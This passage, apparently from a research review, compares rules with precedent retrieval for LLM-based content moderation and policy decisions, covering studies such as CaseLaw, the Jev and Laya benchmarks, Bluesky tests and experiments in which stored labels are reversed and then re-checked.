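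When only one case is retrieved (k = 1), the judge can't affect the result. If the judge accepts the case, that case's decision applies, and if the judge rejects it, the rule for empty selections applies the same decision. Computed decisions, the vote and the best possible selection therefore all have the same accuracy. With more cases their accuracies can differ, and Chen and Zhang interpret the gap between the computed decisions and the vote as the judge's contribution, but they don't state its size or test whether it differs from zero. Binding precedents clearly beat rules in this study, but it is unclear how much of that advantage came from the judges and how much from the stored decisions.

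The curve for the best possible selection approaches 100% as k grows, but with two possible decisions it would do so even if the retrieved cases were useless. If each past case had only a 50% chance of matching the target, at least one would match 87.5% of the time among three cases and 97% among five. Chen and Zhang take the curve to mean that a correct selection is nearly always available, but a perfect score shows only that the retrieved cases are varied enough to justify the right decision, and usually the wrong one as well.

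Accuracy did not rise steadily with the window size k. Among people who had seen toxic posts but had not been targeted by them, it levelled off at about three cases. Among people who had been targeted, it dipped at small windows before recovering. In r/Coronavirus it also dipped at small windows, then recovered and levelled off at about five cases. In r/Games it was still improving at ten. In r/AmItheAsshole it rose and then fell, and even at the best k it was not significantly above the rule condition (p = 0.079).

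The paper's abstract recommends larger windows, but the experiment did not demonstrate a gain from them, because none of the differences between neighbouring window sizes was significant. The recommendation is still reasonable as a precaution. A very small window may miss the relevant case, and a community without known answers can't find out the window size at which its own results stop improving.

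Chen and Zhang also simulated the smaller windows: the judges marked all fifteen cases, and the researchers then dropped any marks outside the smaller window. This should be accurate for the model, since it judged every case in a separate request. But people might have read more carefully if they had only five cases, and the simulation can't capture that. If fatigue was a problem in r/AmItheAsshole, actually giving people a short list could have worked better there than the curve suggests.

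### Letting the cases vote

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) removed the judge entirely. The researchers work at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network known abroad as RedNote, and their main test concerns posts that stir up hostility between men and women. Twenty moderators labelled 50,000 public posts as safe, low-risk, mid-risk or high-risk. The researchers made 40,000 of these available as past cases and used 5,000 for tuning and 5,000 for the final test.

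A specially trained model called NoteCap turns each post into a structured description that includes its suspicious phrases word for word, its main claim, its topic and its type of expression. An embedding model converts the description into a vector, and the software retrieves the 16 most similar past cases. Each case counts as one vote for its label, but only if its similarity to the new post reaches a threshold stored with that case. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human, whereas Chen and Zhang's procedure would adopt the decision of the closest case.

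The thresholds replace the judge's marks. Lu and colleagues set them by checking on the tuning posts how many violations each candidate threshold would catch and how many safe posts it would wrongly flag. A case whose hostility is only implied gets a higher threshold, so it votes only on very similar posts. The test for whether a precedent applies is therefore fixed before the new post arrives.

They compared the system with several alternatives. The first was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that read the policy but no past cases. The second was the same model, also given examples from the case library but left free to decide. The third was a version fine-tuned on labelled posts, and the fourth was Class-RAG, a fine-tuned classifier that reads the policy together with retrieved examples. The table gives recall, the share of posts at a given risk level that the system placed there, averaged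 over the four levels. Precision, the share of posts placed at a level that belonged there, is averaged the same way and is within one point of recall in every row.

| Method | Recall, original policy | Recall, after policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases vote, no judge | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Model with examples, decides freely | 64.9% | 53.8% |
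| Model with policy only | 49.8% | 46.1% |

The first column comes close to the missing comparison between binding and non-binding precedents for a model. The vote and the freely deciding Qwen model drew on the same library, and the vote did 19 points better. But Lu and colleagues don't say how many examples the model saw or whether it saw NoteCap's descriptions, so part of the difference may come from what the model had to read. They also didn't have a model mark the 16 retrieved cases before the vote. Doing so would have measured what a judge adds, as Chen and Zhang's curves were meant to.

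The policy change introduced four exemptions. For example, a post about the pain of missing a former partner no longer counted as hostile, nor did a factual account of one person's behaviour that drew no conclusion about men or women in general. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. To apply such a change without retraining a model or rewriting a prompt, moderators search the library by keyword and by similarity to a few sample posts, inspect the results and relabel the affected cases.

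With the library relabelled, the vote's recall fell by only about one point, while the fine-tuned model and Class-RAG lost 11 to 13 points. The comparison favours the vote in some respects, because the freely deciding model kept its old examples by design and Lu and colleagues don't report retraining the fine-tuned systems on the new labels. The benchmark also came with a revised label for every post, so the result doesn't include the mistakes moderators would make in finding the affected cases. The result shows that relabelling cases is enough to change the system's decisions, but not whether the system outperforms a freshly retrained classifier.

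These scores aren't comparable with Chen and Zhang's either. The target labels were more consistent than those in ordinary moderation logs, because moderators had to redo a batch unless a double-blind review of a sample found more than 95% agreement. Lu and colleagues repeated the test on comments from three Reddit forums, using labels from an existing dataset. The vote again did best, with precision of 87% to 90% and recall of 90% to 92%.

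Most of the system's advantage seems to come from how it describes the cases. On a balanced set of 2,000 posts, sorted only into safe and unsafe, accuracy was 66.7% when the vectors came from the raw posts, 73.5% when they came from a language model's summaries and 86.6% when they came from NoteCap's descriptions. Vectors from raw text match posts that merely share a setting or a subject, a weakness that Chen and Zhang leave to the judge. NoteCap reduces it beforehand by selecting which features of a post count towards similarity. It learned to do this from 100,000 posts that people had annotated, so the procedure still relies on human judgement, but people supplied it earlier and only once for all cases.

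That makes the system very repeatable. In five runs on the same posts with NoteCap, the five closest cases never changed. When GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the descriptions instead, the closest cases changed at least once for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones. They changed more often with the other two general models. So removing the judge is not enough to make the system repeatable if the model that writes the descriptions still varies between runs.

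A wider window helped here too, up to a point. As k increased from 4 to 16, recall rose from 76% to 88% for safe posts and from 73% to 82% for unsafe ones, but increasing k to 24 changed neither figure by more than two points. Macro-F1 also rose with the size of the library, from 64.0% with 1,000 cases to 83.8% with 40,000.

Without a judge, though, the vote depends heavily on which cases are in the library. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, macro-F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.3%, and the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Filling three quarters of the library with near-duplicates did similar damage, because every copy counts as a vote. A forum that leaves most comments up and sees the same insults every week would have both problems if it used its moderation log unedited.

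## Moderation tests of newer models given rules, cases or both

Chen and Zhang gave each judge either rules or past cases, but not both. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (October 2026), Mazzoni and Failla tested rules, past cases and both together on the same comments.

The two models, Jev and Laya, each read a comment, the rules or past cases that come with it, and a list of possible answers. Instead of writing text, they return one answer and a probability for every option. TypeSafe AI, which introduced Jev in September 2026, calls this kind of model a System One Model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. Jev's design is secret. Laya is open source and uses a fairly small model built for analysing text.

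Two of the datasets come with written rules. PluRule contains pairs of Reddit comments from the same discussion, one that broke a particular rule of its forum and one that counts as compliant. The model must pick the broken rule from the forum's list or answer "no rules broken". In HateModerate, the model does the same task with single sentences and the 41 parts of Facebook's hate-speech policy. An answer is correct only if it names the exact rule or rightly finds no violation. Since half of the PluRule comments are compliant, a system that always answers "no rules broken" would score 50%. On HateModerate, where about 59% of the sentences are violations, it would score about 41%.

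In the rule condition, the model saw either every rule of the forum or all 41 policies. In a second condition, Mazzoni and Failla added the five most similar past cases with their decisions. For PluRule, these cases had to come from the same forum. A third condition gave the model only the precedents, and it could answer only "no rules broken" or name a rule that one of the five precedents had broken. A fourth kept the same answer options and added the text of the rules among them. The precedents were non-binding throughout.

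| Given to the model | Six largest forums | All forums | HateModerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev: all rules | 52.7% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
| Jev: all rules and precedents | 65.1% | 53.6% | 51.6% |
| Jev: precedents only | 72.5% | 58.3% | 50.9% |
| Jev: precedents and the text of their rules | 71.1% | 58.2% | 50.8% |
| Laya: all rules | 38.1% | 35.8% | 6.2% |
| Laya: all rules and precedents | 36.7% | 37.1% | 15.5% |
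| Laya: precedents only | 46.9% | 47.3% | 22.6% |
| Laya: precedents and the text of their rules | 48.9% | 49.3% | 22.6% |
| Always "no rules broken" | 50% | 50% | about 41% |

The cleanest comparison is between all rules alone and all rules with precedents, because the model chooses from the same answers in both. Precedents raised Jev's accuracy by 12.4 points in the six largest forums, 5.2 points across all forums and 22.2 points on HateModerate. Each test had thousands of decisions, so chance can't plausibly explain any of these gains. Laya's accuracy fell by 1.4 points in the six largest forums, rose by 1.4 across all forums and rose by about 9 on HateModerate, but it stayed below the do-nothing baseline in all three tests.

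Across all forums, Jev with rules did slightly worse than a baseline that never finds a violation, and with precedents added it beat that baseline by only 3.6 points. The task is hard for general models too. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, reached 57.7% when it could also read the surrounding discussion.

Exact-match accuracy makes the baseline look better than it is, though, because half of the comments need no action. In the six largest forums, adding precedents raised the share of violations for which Jev chose the right rule from 37.1% to 62.3%, while the share of compliant comments it cleared barely changed (68.3% and 67.8%). Jev therefore got better at telling cases apart. Laya chose the right rule for 1.6% of violations with rules alone and 5.4% with precedents added, and it cleared fewer compliant comments.

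The precedents in the six-forum test came from the same pool of comments as the test cases, although never from the same pair. To check whether this mattered, Mazzoni and Failla repeated the test with precedents from the training data only and a fuller version of the prompt. Jev gained 11.4 and 12.9 points on two held-out sets. The gain across all forums was smaller, probably because there were fewer relevant precedents. Jev gained 9.3 points on a catch-all group of rules, where the retrieved precedents included the broken rule 63% of the time, but only 2.3 points on rules about titles, where the figure was 15%.

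### What the rules add to the precedents

Jev scored highest on PluRule with precedents alone. Some of that advantage comes from the shorter list of answers, so the result doesn't by itself show that the full rulebook lowered its accuracy. Mazzoni and Failla also tested Jev without precedents, after deleting every rule that never came up in the training data. Across all forums, this raised its accuracy from 48.4% to 54.7%, a larger gain than from adding precedents. But Jev chose the right rule for only 24.1% of violations, down from 35.3%. It had fewer rules to choose from and answered "no rules broken" more often, which raised its overall accuracy.

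The two conditions with the short list offer the same answers, so comparing them shows what the text of the rules adds once the model has precedents. Adding the rules didn't improve Jev's accuracy, which fell from 72.5% to 71.1% in the six largest forums and by 0.1 points in the other two tests. Precedents did help Jev when it already had the rules.

This fits with *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026), which tested written criteria alone. The study gave Jev, Laya and several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, posts from four hate-speech datasets, with and without the dataset's definition of hate speech. Adding the definition changed up to 28% of a model's answers. It significantly improved the match with human labels in 29% of the comparisons and significantly worsened it in another 29%. If written criteria help models this little, even moderately useful precedents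 can help more.

### Replacing the policy names with arbitrary labels

Even when Jev wasn't given the text of the rules, each precedent included the rule's name, which can convey most of what a rule forbids. On HateModerate, Mazzoni and Failla removed this information too. They replaced each policy's name with a meaningless code, the same one for every case under that policy, and left the five precedents otherwise unchanged. A model can't choose between two codes using prior knowledge of what a dehumanising comparison is, so it has to infer from the precedents which kind of sentence goes with which code.

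Jev's exact-match accuracy was slightly higher with the codes (52.5%) than with the names (50.9%). It was also more accurate with the codes on whether a sentence violated any policy at all (83.3% against 78.2%). With the names, Jev chose the exact policy for more of the violating sentences (44.1% against 40.7%), but it also flagged more harmless ones. Laya's exact-match accuracy was also about two points higher with the codes.

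Jev therefore relied mainly on the cases and not on the meaning of the names. It's less clear that Jev learned anything about the policies from the cases. Copying the code of the most similar sentence would work equally well under either kind of label, and so would a vote among the retrieved cases, which Lu and colleagues used. Mazzoni and Failla don't report results for such a vote, so we can't tell how much Jev improved on it. The short list also made the task easier, since five precedents leave at most six possible answers.

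### Why precedents failed to help Laya

Laya's trouble with precedents is easier to see in tests without rules. Mazzoni and Failla asked both models whether a post was offensive, with or without five similar labelled posts as precedents. They measured how often a model gives a random offensive post a higher score than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. On about 14,000 tweets, precedents raised this figure from 0.789 to 0.816 for Jev but lowered it from 0.800 to 0.702 for Laya.

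Laya recognised offensive tweets at least as well as Jev until it was given examples. With them, the share of tweets it called offensive rose from 34% to 74%. On a second dataset the share rose from 61% to 97%, and Laya's scores barely separated offensive posts from harmless ones. The examples apparently made Laya more likely to flag any post, offensive or not, so a platform that added past cases to such a model would remove far more harmless posts.

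### Bluesky's policy as instructions or as examples

Jev and Laya are unusual models, but *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models that read both text and images. The test used 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. A quarter were random posts, a quarter had a warning label from Bluesky's moderation service, and a quarter closely resembled labelled posts but had no label themselves. The last quarter came from verified organisations such as news outlets and were all harmless. Two of the researchers judged every post, and a third settled their disagreements.

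In the instruction condition, the model received about 3,000 words of policy, including short descriptions of labels such as "rude" and "threat", Bluesky's community guidelines, and detailed rules on what falls under each label. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so Majumdar and colleagues reconstructed the detailed rules from other documents, including the manual for the image classifier Bluesky uses. In the example condition, they kept the short descriptions and replaced everything else with ten past posts for each of nine unsafe labels, plus ten safe posts. The study therefore compares long rules with short rules plus non-binding precedents.

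The scores below measure how well unsafe posts were found, using F1, which combines precision and recall in one number. They are for the best of three ways to choose the examples.

| Model | Random posts, instructions | Random posts, examples | Unlabelled look-alikes, instructions | Unlabelled look-alikes, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
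| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Neither instructions nor examples clearly worked better. Only about 27 of the random posts were unsafe, so even Gemma 4's drop from 0.52 to 0.47 may be due to chance. The look-alikes are a better test because about a third of them were unsafe, but the differences there are small, and some favour the instructions while others favour the examples. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, the three models scored between 0.91 and 0.93 under both conditions, but flagging every one of those posts would also have scored 0.91. Several weaker open models did worse with examples than with instructions. The examples also cost more to use, because many contain images. Running GPT-5.6 on the whole benchmark cost $63 with the full instructions and $2,001 with the examples.

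### When the most similar cases are the worst examples

Majumdar and colleagues chose examples at random, by how typical they were of their label, or by how similar they were to the new post. Case law grounding relies on similarity, but choosing similar examples produced the worst results here. Across ten models, the models wrongly flagged 13.6% of harmless random posts when given typical examples, 17.2% with random examples and 28.7% with similar ones. They wrongly labelled posts as rude 523 times with typical examples and 1,247 times with similar ones.

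The quotas probably explain much of this. Chen and Zhang retrieved the most similar cases regardless of the decision, so if a forum had usually left such comments up, most of the precedents were decisions to keep. Majumdar and colleagues retrieved the ten most similar posts *for each label*, so the examples didn't show how often similar posts are fine. For a harmless joke containing a swear word, the model would see ten similar posts that Bluesky had labelled rude and ten safe posts from news outlets and public bodies, which seldom swear.

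Mazzoni and Failla used posts from the same benchmark without such quotas and replaced the images with captions. When they gave Jev the five most similar posts regardless of label, its accuracy on whether a post was safe rose from 84.0% to 86.7%. Their precedents also had an advantage because the same researchers had labelled both them and the test posts. The examples in the original study had Bluesky's labels. The researchers disagreed with about one in six of those labels, so a model that followed the examples faithfully would sometimes be marked wrong.

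### Agreement between models

Majumdar and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement but is less sensitive to lopsided votes. They counted two models as agreeing only if both chose the same label. On posts that Bluesky had labelled, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 reached an AC1 of 0.78 with instructions, while Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 reached 0.82 with examples. These are different pairs of models, so the gap doesn't show that examples raise agreement, and Majumdar and colleagues consider the two approaches comparable in consistency. Agreement was higher on the other sets of posts, at least partly because most of those posts were plainly safe.

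Precedents can even increase disagreement between two models if only one uses them well. Two models with accuracies p and q must disagree on at least |p − q| of the cases, because their answers differ whenever one is right and the other is wrong. In the six largest PluRule forums, Jev and Laya must have disagreed on at least 14.6% of comments when given only the rules, and on at least 28.4% when also given precedents. Mazzoni and Failla don't report the actual disagreement, which was probably higher in both conditions.

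Models can also reach the same decision for different reasons. After each decision with the full instructions, Majumdar and colleagues asked the model to quote the parts of the policy that supported it. They then ranked the 177 rules by how often each model cited them and calculated the correlation between models' rankings, where 1 means an identical order. For Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, the correlation was 0.82 on posts where the two chose the same label and 0.58 where they didn't. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.48.

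This is weaker evidence of shared reasoning than it looks. A model that has just labelled a post "rude" will naturally quote the definition of rudeness, so models that agree on the label will tend to agree on the citation too. The correlations also compare overall citation frequencies, not the citations for each post. And a quotation supplied after the decision may not reflect how the model made it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied slurs that members of the targeted group use with pride or affection, and found that explicit definitions changed models' justifications more than their decisions. Majumdar and colleagues don't report a matching measure of which past cases the models relied on, so we can't tell whether rules or cases produce more agreement on reasons.

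### Human preference as the target outcome

When Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 disagreed, two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision, choosing either model, both or neither. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (the version of kappa for two raters), was only 0.27. It was 0.25 when they judged which model had cited the policy better.

The same study reports a kappa of 0.813 for the original labelling of the posts, so people can apply this policy fairly consistently. The low figure comes from posts on which two capable models had already disagreed, and from a question with four possible answers. Even in the original labelling, the two researchers at first disagreed on 163 of the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, about as often as moderators did in the studies that Koshy and colleagues cite.

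Some contested posts were easier to judge than others. The researchers preferred Gemma 4's decision in 89% of the cases where it chose "sexual" and Qwen3.5 chose "porn". Where Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen3.5 called it safe, the researchers agreed with each other on the better decision only 40% of the time. A judge could match both of them on that 40% but at most one of them on the rest, so its average accuracy against the two can't exceed 40% + 60%/2 = 70%. If an experiment used one person's preferences as the correct answers for such posts, it could show a gain from precedents that would disappear with a different person. For contested posts, it would be better to use the judgements of a larger group and report how divided the group was.

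### Other comparisons of rules and past decisions

*Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) compared written rules with past decisions in 97 Reddit forums. ChatGPT predicted which comments moderators had removed with an F1 of 0.70 when given only the forum's name and 0.68 when also given the official rules. A small classifier trained on each forum's own past decisions reached 0.81. The two differed in model as well as information, and the classifier was trained on thousands of cases rather than shown a few with each decision. But the same kind of classifier reached only 0.73 when trained on pooled decisions from 60 forums, with no information about which forum a comment came from. This supports Mazzoni and Failla's choice to take precedents from the same forum.

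The official rules did help in some forums with unusual norms. In r/Games, they raised ChatGPT's F1 from 0.57 to 0.70, although the classifier trained on past decisions still did better, at 0.85. GPT-4 Turbo had struggled with the same forum's 27 detailed rules, so a long rulebook can be better than none but still much less effective than past decisions.

Two other studies combined rules and cases without separating their effects. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, gave GPT-4o-mini a policy for classifying requests to a music platform, and found that its accuracy rose as they added facts and examples together. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, tested whether models refuse harmful requests, and compared a long safety code with a short one plus illustrative cases. When the requests came with a misleading justification,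 LLaMA-3-70B complied with 51.1% of them under the long code and 38.8% under the short code with cases. Without any safety instructions, it complied with 39.3%, so the long code raised compliance more than the short code with cases lowered it. The smaller LLaMA-3-8B complied with 19.4% without instructions, 62.3% with the long code and 55.6% with the short code and cases, so both sets of instructions raised its compliance.

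### How the gains compare with the earlier ones

Jev's results confirm, on far larger samples than Chen and Zhang had, that precedents can make a model more accurate than rules alone. Chen and Zhang asked only whether to keep or remove a comment, so we compare their gains with Jev's accuracy on whether a comment broke any rule, ignoring which rule it chose. Replacing the rules with precedents raised that accuracy by 10.3 points in the six largest forums and 7.0 points on HateModerate. Adding precedents to the rules raised it by 6.7 and 5.4 points. GPT-4 Turbo had gained between 9.2 and 30.0 points on comment moderation, so Jev's gains are near or below the bottom of that range. Most of Jev's 22-point gain on HateModerate came from naming the right policy, which the earlier studies didn't test.

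The gains don't extend to every model or every way of choosing cases. Laya hardly benefited on Reddit comments, and the strongest models on Bluesky posts did about as well with detailed instructions as with examples. Neither result contradicts Chen and Zhang's finding about binding precedents, because none of these models had to follow the examples. There is less evidence on agreement. In 2023, binding precedents raised agreement between people, but the 2026 studies don't clearly show that non-binding ones do the same for models. Neither benchmark study reports how consistently a model answers when given the same prompt again.

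## Experiments that change the decisions or facts in the past cases

A past case gives a judge both the facts of that case and the decision recorded for it. The moderation experiments supplied the two together, and Chen and Zhang's procedure assumes that the recorded decisions are right. In Yao's customer-service experiments, a language model reads a written policy, a request for a refund or similar claim, and three past cases, then answers APPROVE or DENY. Its instructions are to apply the policy to the facts of the request, so the past cases are non-binding. Yao keeps the policy and the request the same and changes either the facts of the past cases or their recorded decisions, called labels, while holding the other fixed.

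### Borderline requests and their near-copies

The main experiment uses nine public policies, among them Steam's refund rules, Airbnb's rebooking policy and the US tax authority's rules for waiving penalties. One of the researchers paraphrased each policy into five or six criteria and wrote 310 requests that looked like close calls. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided every request four times without precedents, and the researchers kept the 65 that it approved once, twice or three times. This filter is rough, since a request that the model approves only 5% of the time still has a 19% chance of being kept. But the model later approved the kept requests in 55.1% of its decisions, so their overall approval rate was close to half.

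The same researcher wrote six near-copies of each request by changing one to five entries in its fact sheet. Under the policy, three should be approved and three denied. Three annotators who didn't know the researcher's answers judged 20 of the 390 near-copies and agreed with the researcher on all 20.

A second set of 34 borderline requests uses the policies of six invented organisations, which no model can have seen in training. DeepSeek drafted the near-copies for this set, and the researchers kept only those that DeepSeek decided as intended twice in a row. Two more models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, also decided these requests, and the researchers repeated the public-policy experiment with Luna.

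In one of the public-policy requests, a customer wants Steam to refund a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update removed the co-op mode advertised on the store page. Steam guarantees a refund if the customer requests it within 14 days of purchase and has played for less than two hours. It reviews other requests at its discretion, so the policy permits Steam to grant or refuse this one.

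The three near-copies that should be denied keep the co-op complaint. In one, the customer wants a refund for in-game currency, which the policy excludes for games by other publishers. In another, Steam has banned the customer from that game for cheating, which ends the right to a refund. In the third, the customer bought the game 200 days ago and played it for 120 hours. In the near-copies that should be approved, only the playing time changes, to between 40 and 90 minutes.

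| Past cases shown with the request | DeepSeek approved |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 6 times |
| Deniable cases labelled DENY | 0 of 6 |
| Deniable cases labelled APPROVE | 6 of 6 |
| Deniable cases without labels | 0 of 6 |
| Approvable cases without labels | 0 of 6 |

With the APPROVE labels, DeepSeek wrote that the complaint was valid grounds for a discretionary refund, "as in similar past cases". Two of those three refunds would have broken an explicit rule.

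### The label effect and the facts contrast

For all 65 requests, the researchers combined two sets of facts with three kinds of label. Each cell of the table shows DeepSeek's approval rate over 390 decisions, six for each request.

| Facts of the three past cases | Labelled APPROVE | Without labels | Labelled DENY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvable | 44.1% | 33.1% | 5.6% |
| Deniable | 73.6% | 59.2% | 28.7% |

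The label effect is the approval rate with APPROVE labels minus the rate with DENY labels, averaged over the two sets of facts:

((44.1 − 5.6) + (73.6 − 28.7)) / 2 = 41.7 points.

The facts contrast uses only the column without labels, where the model sees no past decisions. It is the approval rate beside approvable cases minus the rate beside deniable ones:

33.1 − 59.2 = −26.1 points,

or −26.2 from the unrounded rates. The label effect is positive and the facts contrast negative in all nine policies. The other models gave similar results where the researchers tested them (95% intervals in brackets).

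| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label effect, public policies | +41.7 (31.3 to 52.0) | +32.7 (22.2 to 41.9) | not tested |
| Label effect, invented policies | +53.7 (40.7 to 66.7) | +31.2 (18.4 to 44.6) | +30.9 (16.9 to 45.7) |
| Facts contrast, public policies | −26.2 (−40.0 to −12.8) | −21.0 (−35.4 to −9.5) | not tested |

These requests were close calls for DeepSeek, but not necessarily for Luna. Without precedents, Luna decided 45 of the 65 public-policy requests the same way in all six tries. The labels still changed its decisions on those 45 requests, where the label effect was 27.2 points, compared with 45.0 points on the other 20.

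Letting DeepSeek reason before it answered lowered its label effect on the invented policies from 55.1 to 37.5 points. Reasoning also cut its approval rate without precedents from 54.4% to 25.0%, and this lower starting point may explain part of the drop in the label effect.

In the six-cell table, wrong labels also changed DeepSeek's approval rate much more than correct ones did. When the labels fit the facts, the rate was 44.1% beside past cases labeled approved and 28.7% beside those labeled denied, a difference of 15.4 points. When the labels contradicted the facts, the rates were 73.6% and 5.6%, a difference of 68.0 points. The label effect and the facts contrast partly cancel when the labels fit the facts and add up when they contradict them.

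There may be a sensible reason for this. If Steam has refunded someone who played for 120 hours, it would be odd to refuse someone who played for three. But refusing the 120-hour player has little bearing on whether to refund the three-hour one. Lawyers call the first argument *a fortiori*, and it is a good one if the record has authority. Here, however, the model's instructions gave authority to the written policy, and the record was wrong.

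DeepSeek also approved fewer requests with correct precedents of either kind than the 55.1% it approved without any. A company that added a few correctly decided near-copies of either kind to each borderline request would therefore have approved fewer requests.

### Why approvable cases lower approval

The negative facts contrast is surprising because one might expect a request to benefit from resembling cases that deserve approval. Most of the contrast comes from the approvable cases. Unlabelled approvable near-copies lowered DeepSeek's approval by 22.3 points compared with a database search that returned nothing. Deniable near-copies raised it by 6.7 points, which could be chance.

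Yao offers two possible explanations. The first is that the model learns from the approvable cases what the request lacks. If the customers in those three cases all played for less than two hours, three hours of play stands out as a reason for denial. This can be a reasonable way to use examples, but the model may give the missing feature too much weight when the policy doesn't make it decisive. The second is that strong cases raise the model's standard, much as an average essay looks worse after three excellent ones. The model would then become stricter whatever the request lacked.

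The approvable cases lowered DeepSeek's approval about as much on requests that the three annotators would have approved as on requests they would have denied. The annotators judged 40 of the requests from the written policy alone and settled on a joint answer for each. They would have approved 19 and denied 20, and found too little information to decide one. DeepSeek's facts contrast was −24.6 points on the requests they would have approved and −23.3 on those they would have denied. If the approvable cases had merely helped the model notice good reasons for denial, they should have lowered approval mainly on the requests that deserved denial.

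This rules out the facts contrast being only a correction, but it doesn't decide between the two readings, because a model that gives too much weight to missing features would also deny requests that people approve. The comparison is also imprecise. The interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −25.2 to +23.5 points, so the effect could be much stronger in one of them.

A better test would use approvable cases that are strong for reasons unrelated to anything the request lacks. If approval still fell, the model would be applying a stricter standard. The researchers partly did this by borrowing past cases from other requests, and approval fell there too. But for 52 of the 65 requests, every borrowed approvable case relied on a rule that the request's own approvable near-copies also used, so it could reveal the same weakness. For the other 13, the contrast was −28.2 points,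 with an interval from −50.0 to +9.3, and most of those borrowed sets still partly overlapped.

In another run, DeepSeek itself decided three clear cases before the borderline request in the same conversation. It approved the borderline request 9.4 points less often after three approvable cases than after three deniable ones, but the interval included zero. The model's own earlier verdicts could also have separately influenced its decision. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, found that a history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts shifted later verdicts by about five points on average, and by more on items the model was unsure about.

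### Past cases from another request

Real archives seldom contain three near-copies of a new request. The researchers therefore repeated the DeepSeek experiment in two versions. One version used each request's own near-copies, and the other used the near-copies of a different borderline request, chosen at random from those under the same policy.

| DeepSeek, public policies | Own near-copies | Another request's near-copies |
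|---|---|---|
| Label effect | +42.7 | +9.0 |
| Facts contrast | −29.0 | −22.3 |

The label effect fell by almost four fifths, and its interval (0.0 to 16.5) reaches zero. This suggests that DeepSeek follows a recorded decision mainly when the past case closely resembles the new one, as a careful judge would. However, the two sets of cases also differed in the rules they involved, so similarity may not fully explain the drop.

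The facts contrast shrank much less. As a result, we calculate from the published averages that DeepSeek approved about 7 points less often beside correctly approved borrowed cases than beside correctly denied ones. The researchers give no interval for this difference, and it may well be zero, but it offers no sign that correct decisions in loosely related cases move new decisions in the same direction.

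Labels also had little influence on clear cases. The researchers gave borrowed precedents to 72 requests that had not passed the filter, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied. The label effect was 4.0 points, compared with 11.5 on the borderline requests in the same test. On requests that DeepSeek always denied without precedents, the effect was −0.3 points.

These requests had no near-copies of their own, so the small effect may be due as much to the borrowed precedents as to the clarity of the requests. Near-copies moved Luna by 27.2 points even on requests that it had decided the same way all six times.

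A small test with computable answers is consistent with these results. It used the 24 arithmetic cases on which three correctly labelled precedents had raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 79.9% to 93.8%. With the labels reversed, accuracy was 81.2%, so most of the gain disappeared. With so few cases, the difference between correct and reversed labels could be due to chance.

### Re-deciding stored cases before showing them

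If a wrong label can change a new decision, a company might check each past case before using it. Yao tested this by having a model re-decide every retrieved case from its facts, without seeing the stored label, and replacing that label with the model's answer. The checker was either DeepSeek or Haiku. Each was tested both with a separate call for each case and with a first pass over the cases together, followed by separate calls only for the doubtful or closest ones.

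The store held 468 cases under the invented policies. The researchers reversed up to half of the labels, and DeepSeek decided the 34 borderline requests, seeing with each one the three stored cases that best matched it in a keyword search. When a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, about 58% of these sets of three contain at least one wrong label.

The researchers had planned to score how far DeepSeek's decisions moved in the same direction as the errors in the labels it saw. If those labels included too many approvals, a change from denial to approval counted as +1 and the opposite change as −1. With a quarter of the labels wrong and no checking, the score was +15.7 points. The researchers wanted the check to cut this score by at least 70%, but its four versions cut it by 31% to 50%, and even these reductions could be due to chance.

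Part of the shortfall arises because the score includes mistakes that the checkers make even when every stored label is right. In an additional analysis, the researchers therefore measured how far decisions moved toward the incorrect stored labels. The table gives the results with a quarter of the labels wrong, either at random or among the cases that the search ranked highest.

| What DeepSeek saw | Random errors | Errors in top-ranked cases |
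|---|---|---|
| Stored labels | +18.3 | +40.2 |
| Stored labels, with an instruction to re-derive each past decision | +10.8 | +39.2 |
| Stored labels, majority of four runs | +17.6 | +43.1 |
| Labels re-decided by a model | −2.0 to +5.9 | +4.9 to +9.8 |
| Past cases without labels | +2.9 | +16.7 |
| No past cases | +7.8 | +18.6 |

By this measure, re-deciding the cases removed most of the movement. When the errors were in the closest cases, asking DeepSeek to re-derive the past decisions while it could still see them hardly helped. Taking the majority answer over four runs didn't help at all, because every run used the same wrong labels.

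The last two rows show that zero isn't quite the right baseline. DeepSeek's decisions without past cases still moved by 18.6 points in the right-hand column, even though the model saw no wrong labels. The change is measured from decisions made with fully correct labels, and a model without labels loses the influence of the correct ones too.

Checking may also change decisions needlessly when the record has no errors. In that case, DeepSeek's decisions after a check differed from its decisions without one 21.6% to 30.4% of the time. Repeating the unchecked procedure changed 14.7% of decisions, and the increase over that rate was clearly above zero for only one of the four versions.

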